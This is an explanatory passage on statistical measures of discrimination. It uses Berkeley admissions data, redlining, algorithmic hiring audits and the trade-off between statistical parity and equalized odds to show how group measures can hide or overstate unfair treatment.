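| Department | Men admitted / applied | Women admitted / applied | Mean difference | Impact ratio | Odds ratio |
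|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 / 825 (62%) | 89 / 108 (82%) | −0.20 | 1.33 | 0.35 |
| B | 353 / 560 (63%) | 17 / 25 (68%) | −0.05 | 1.08 | 0.80 |
| C | 120 / 325 (37%) | 202 / 593 (34%) | 0.03 | 0.92 | 1.13 |
| D | 138 / 417 (33%) | 131 / 375 (35%) | −0.02 | 1.06 | 0.92 |
| E | 53 / 191 (28%) | 94 / 393 (24%) | 0.04 | 0.86 | 1.22 |
| F | 22 / 373 (6%) | 24 / 341 (7%) | −0.01 | 1.19 | 0.83 |
| All six | 1,198 / 2,691 (45%) | 557 / 1,835 (30%) | 0.14 | 0.68 | 1.84 |

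Women were at a clear disadvantage overall by all three measures, yet they had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments. The overall impact ratio is well below four-fifths, but only department A would fail the four-fifths rule, and there men's admission rate was 0.75 times women's.

The reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because men and women applied to different departments. About half the men but only 7% of the women applied to A or B, which admitted 64% of their applicants. The other four departments admitted between 6% and 35%. The non-collapsibility of the odds ratio is a separate effect, which occurs even when both groups have the same mix of departments. R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley* also attributes the overall association to the choice of department, but it misreads the odds ratio as meaning that men were almost twice as likely to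 get in, when they were 1.47 times as likely.

To remove the effect of men and women applying to different departments, Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, weight each department's admission rates by its total number of applicants. The weighted average admission rate is 39% for men and 43% for women, which changes the mean difference from 0.14 to −0.04 and the impact ratio from 0.68 to 1.11.

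### The unexplained difference

Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders (2013), in *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making*, turn this kind of adjustment into a measure. They subtract from the mean difference d the part that a legitimate factor explains:

d_u = d − d_e, where d_e = Σ p*(z) [p(z | general) − p(z | protected)].

Here z is a stratum, such as a department, and p(z | general) is the share of the general group that falls in that stratum. p*(z) is the acceptance rate the stratum should have. The recommended value is the average of the two groups' actual acceptance rates in that stratum.

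At Berkeley, the explained part d_e is 0.18, so the unexplained difference is 0.14 − 0.18 = −0.04. The choice of department accounts for more than the whole gap, and the remaining difference favours women.

The result depends on p*. The unexplained difference is −0.001 if the men's actual rates are the standard and −0.07 if the women's are. Most of this variation comes from department A, where women's admission rate was 20 percentage points higher. That department received 31% of the men's applications but only 6% of the women's, so its weight changes a lot with the standard. None of the three versions shows a disadvantage for women, but the advantage they show ranges from almost none to seven points.

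In *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders object to methods that try to remove the entire gap between groups without testing whether part of it is explainable. Closing the whole gap at Berkeley by admitting more women would have taken about 260 extra admissions, compared with about 32 to raise women's rates to the men's in C and E, the only two departments where women had the lower rate.

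### When the explanation is itself suspect

Adjusting for department assumes that department is a legitimate explanation. The usual counterexample is redlining, in which banks refused loans to residents of certain neighbourhoods. As Žliobaitė points out, such a bank treats neighbours alike whatever their race, but it harms the group that mostly lives in the excluded areas.

Suppose a bank approves 80% of applicants from one neighbourhood and 20% from another. Three-quarters of the general group live in the first and three-quarters of the protected group in the second, so the bank approves 65% of the general group and 35% of the protected group. The mean difference is 0.30. Within each neighbourhood it is 0, so the formula treats the whole difference as explained by neighbourhood. If the bank approves fewer applicants from the second neighbourhood because of who lives there, the whole difference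 is discrimination, and the adjustment hides it.

The same objection could apply to Berkeley. If professors had discouraged women from applying to department A, the choice of department would be one way the university discriminated, and adjusting for it would make the unexplained difference too small. The admissions figures don't show whether this happened. Leaving out a legitimate factor makes the unexplained difference too large, so the difference is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the amount of discrimination.

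### Parity that hides unfair treatment

A neutral value can be just as misleading. Makhlouf and colleagues describe an employer that hires 60% of the men and 60% of the women who apply to be computer engineers, so the mean difference is 0 and the impact ratio and odds ratio are both 1. 30% of the men and 40% of the women are qualified, but the employer rejects half of the qualified women. Among 100 women, it therefore hires 20 of the 40 who are qualified and 40 of the 60 who are not.

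Makhlouf and colleagues add that parity is particularly easy to game. Suppose half of each group is qualified and the employer hires half of each, choosing the general group on merit and the protected group by lottery. Out of every 100 protected applicants, on average 25 qualified people are rejected and 25 unqualified people are hired. These errors cancel out in the group's hiring rate, so no absolute measure can detect them, and people could later cite the poor performance of the unqualified hires as an argument against the group.

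Harms to different groups in different jobs can also cancel out in the overall rates. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical vendor whose software recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, yet recommends men and women at the same overall rate. The paper studies a real vendor, pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play online games. The data cover 4 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The table compares the pooled rates with the share of positions that showed adverse impact, defined as an impact ratio below 0.8 that is also statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

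| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to white rate | Positions with adverse impact on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

Every pooled ratio is well above four-fifths, yet about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black applicants. Grouping the positions by occupation revealed adverse impact only in architecture and engineering. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the rate of the most favoured group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

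The pooled figures mostly diluted the positions that had large disparities with many that had milder ones. This differs somewhat from the example of the doctors and nurses, because few large disparities ran in the opposite direction: only 0.5% of positions showed adverse impact on white applicants. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a similar case, an audit of a public employment service in which overall parity between men and women could mask disparities by age, by salary level and between smaller subgroups.

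The figures for single positions are still absolute measures, and Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict success at work. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, nevertheless says the system "discriminated" in these positions, which assumes the second step of the inference.

### Balanced data and a biased model

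A third way to miss discrimination is to balance the data and assume that a model trained on them will be fair. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with data from an audit study. In such a study, researchers send employers fictitious applications that are alike except for a protected attribute, and compare the replies. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces the design to earlier labour-market research, most famously a 2004 experiment with distinctively white and Black names.

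Sariola and colleagues used data from a study in which researchers sent about 40,000 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants (aged about 30) and 14% of the older ones (aged about 50 or 65). Sariola and colleagues trained models to imitate these decisions. They first applied a common remedy, randomly deleting rejected older applicants from the training data until both groups had the same callback rate, so the mean difference in that data was 0.

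The test compared the models' false positive rates for younger and older applicants. A false positive is an applicant whom the model would call back but whose label in the data is "no callback". The disparity is the younger group's rate minus the older group's, so a positive value means the model favours younger applicants.

The measured disparity depended on which labels were used. A random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) had a disparity of −0.031 when measured against the employers' actual decisions, so it appeared to slightly favour older applicants. Sariola and colleagues then repaired the test labels. They estimated how much age had affected each applicant's chances, then changed some younger applicants' callbacks to rejections and some older applicants' rejections to callbacks until the callback rates were equal. The same model had a disparity of +0.042 against the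 repaired labels, and a neural network had one of 0.095, which is the source of the "≈ 10%" in the paper's abstract.

Deleting résumés equalises the rates but doesn't change the remaining decisions, so the model still learns a pattern in which weaker younger applicants get callbacks and stronger older applicants don't. When Sariola and colleagues also repaired the training labels, the random forest's disparity fell to 0.017.

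*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) says the 10% disparity was found by measuring with audit-study data, but both evaluations used such data, and the repair changed the result. The quality of the repair therefore matters, and nobody knows how good the fictitious applicants really were. The printed procedure also selects the older applicants with the smallest estimated effect of age, while the explanation calls for those whom age affected most, so one of the two is presumably a mistake. The experiment shows convincingly that equal rates in training data don't guarantee a fair model, but the 10% is an estimate from one model and one dataset.

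### Equal rates and equal error rates

A decision-maker who judges both groups equally well may still accept them at different rates. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, analyse when this happens. Statistical parity means equal rates of favourable decisions, and equalized odds, also called separation, means equal error rates.

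Let b be a group's base rate, the share of its members who are truly qualified. Let t be the share of qualified people whom a model accepts, and f the share of unqualified people whom it accepts. The group's favourable rate is then bt + (1 − b)f. If t and f are the same for both groups, subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

d = (b₀ − b₁)(t − f).

The mean difference is 0 only if the base rates are equal or t = f. If t = f, the model accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so it is no better than random selection.

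Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary bank that uses a model to select mortgage applications for closer examination. Of 6,000 experienced workers, 2,000 would repay on time (33%), compared with 200 of 2,000 young workers (10%). In both groups, the model selects 30% of those who would repay on time and 30% of those who wouldn't. It satisfies both criteria but is useless, because it is no more likely to select applicants who would repay on time than those who wouldn't.

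A better model might select 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't. It would select 40% of the experienced workers and 26% of the young ones, an impact ratio of 0.65, although it makes errors equally often in both groups. A perfect model would have a worse impact ratio, 0.30, because it would select 33% of the experienced workers and 10% of the young ones. To raise the young workers' rate to 33%, the bank would have to select about 467 young workers who would not repay, or 26% of all such young workers, while selecting none of the experienced workers who would not repay.

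Bargh and colleagues recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on statistical parity. This is good advice where the true outcomes are known, but a bank usually sees repayment only for the people it lent to, and the outcomes recorded as true in hiring data are often past decisions by employers who may have discriminated. A difference in base rates may also result from earlier unfairness, such as lower pay for the same work, in which case it explains the bank's decisions but doesn't make the wider situation fair.

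### From a group to one person

Suppose that in the hiring example, with rates of 60% and 40%, the groups are equally qualified and discrimination accounts for the whole gap. Even then, the mean difference doesn't show which of the 60 rejected protected applicants would have been hired without discrimination.

The mean difference doesn't even show how many people were harmed. Without discrimination, the employer would have hired 60 protected applicants instead of 40. Perhaps 20 protected applicants lost a job and none gained one. Or perhaps the employer rejected all 60 it would have hired and hired the 40 it would have rejected, for instance because it preferred protected applicants who seemed unlikely to ask for promotion. The net loss is 20 in both cases, so the number of people harmed could be anywhere from 20 to 60, or from a third to all of those rejected.

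*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) starts from the individual decision instead. The method requires access to the scoring system and has four steps.

1. Divide the applicant's characteristics into merit, such as education, and protected attributes with their close proxies.
2. Replace the protected attributes and proxies with the values of a privileged group, and leave merit unchanged.
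3. Score the applicant again. The original score minus the new one is the number of points that the protected characteristics added or took away.
4. Flag the decision if the change moves the applicant across the cut-off.

A group measure can't distinguish between an applicant whose lost points changed the outcome and one whose lost points didn't. If the cut-off is 60, an applicant who scores 58 and would score 63 after the replacement has lost five points and the job. Another who scores 30 and would score 40 has lost ten points but would have failed anyway.

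In a test on US census records that used high income as a stand-in for selection, reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest found 55% of the harmed people. Choosing decisions by group found 6%, hardly better than choosing at random. These figures make the method look better than it is, because Barach defines a harmed person as someone whose result changes in step 4. The test therefore shows how well the size of the shift predicts a change that the same calculation already reveals, not how well the method finds independently established discrimination. The other dataset covers criminal risk scores, and neither contains hiring records.

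The method also can't avoid the dispute about legitimate explanations, since someone must decide what counts as merit. Barach reports that correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio substantially but not to four-fifths, because the merit characteristics were correlated with protected ones. The method won't detect a proxy that the auditor counts as merit or doesn't think of.

### Why absolute measures are still useful

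All of these alternatives need information that an absolute measure can do without. Error rates need true outcomes. Bargh and colleagues note that statistical parity doesn't, and give this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. Žliobaitė points out that if the recorded outcomes are themselves discriminatory, a model that predicts them perfectly has an average error of 0 in both groups, so a measure based on errors shows no discrimination. Conversely, a model that predicts the same value for everyone treats people equally, but it can appear discriminatory because its errors differ between groups. The mean difference of the predictions shows discrimination in the first case and none in the second.

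An absolute measure also doesn't require a decision about what counts as merit. At Berkeley, the unexplained difference ranges from −0.001 to −0.07 depending on the standard, and someone who rejected department as an explanation would return to the overall difference of 0.14. An employer under investigation has a reason to propose whichever explanatory factor removes most of the gap. Two auditors who apply the same absolute measure to the same admissions file will always agree on the overall figure, and that figure prompts the search for an explanation. It also matters in itself to a university deciding which departments to expand, even if every admissions committee was fair.

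In an audit study, an absolute measure can be enough to support a finding of discrimination, because the researchers make the applicants alike and so have no difference in qualifications to adjust for. Across the 38,933 résumés that Sariola and colleagues used, the callback rates of 18.7% and 14.0% give a mean difference of 0.046 and an impact ratio of 0.75. Both can be read directly as effects of age on employers' decisions.
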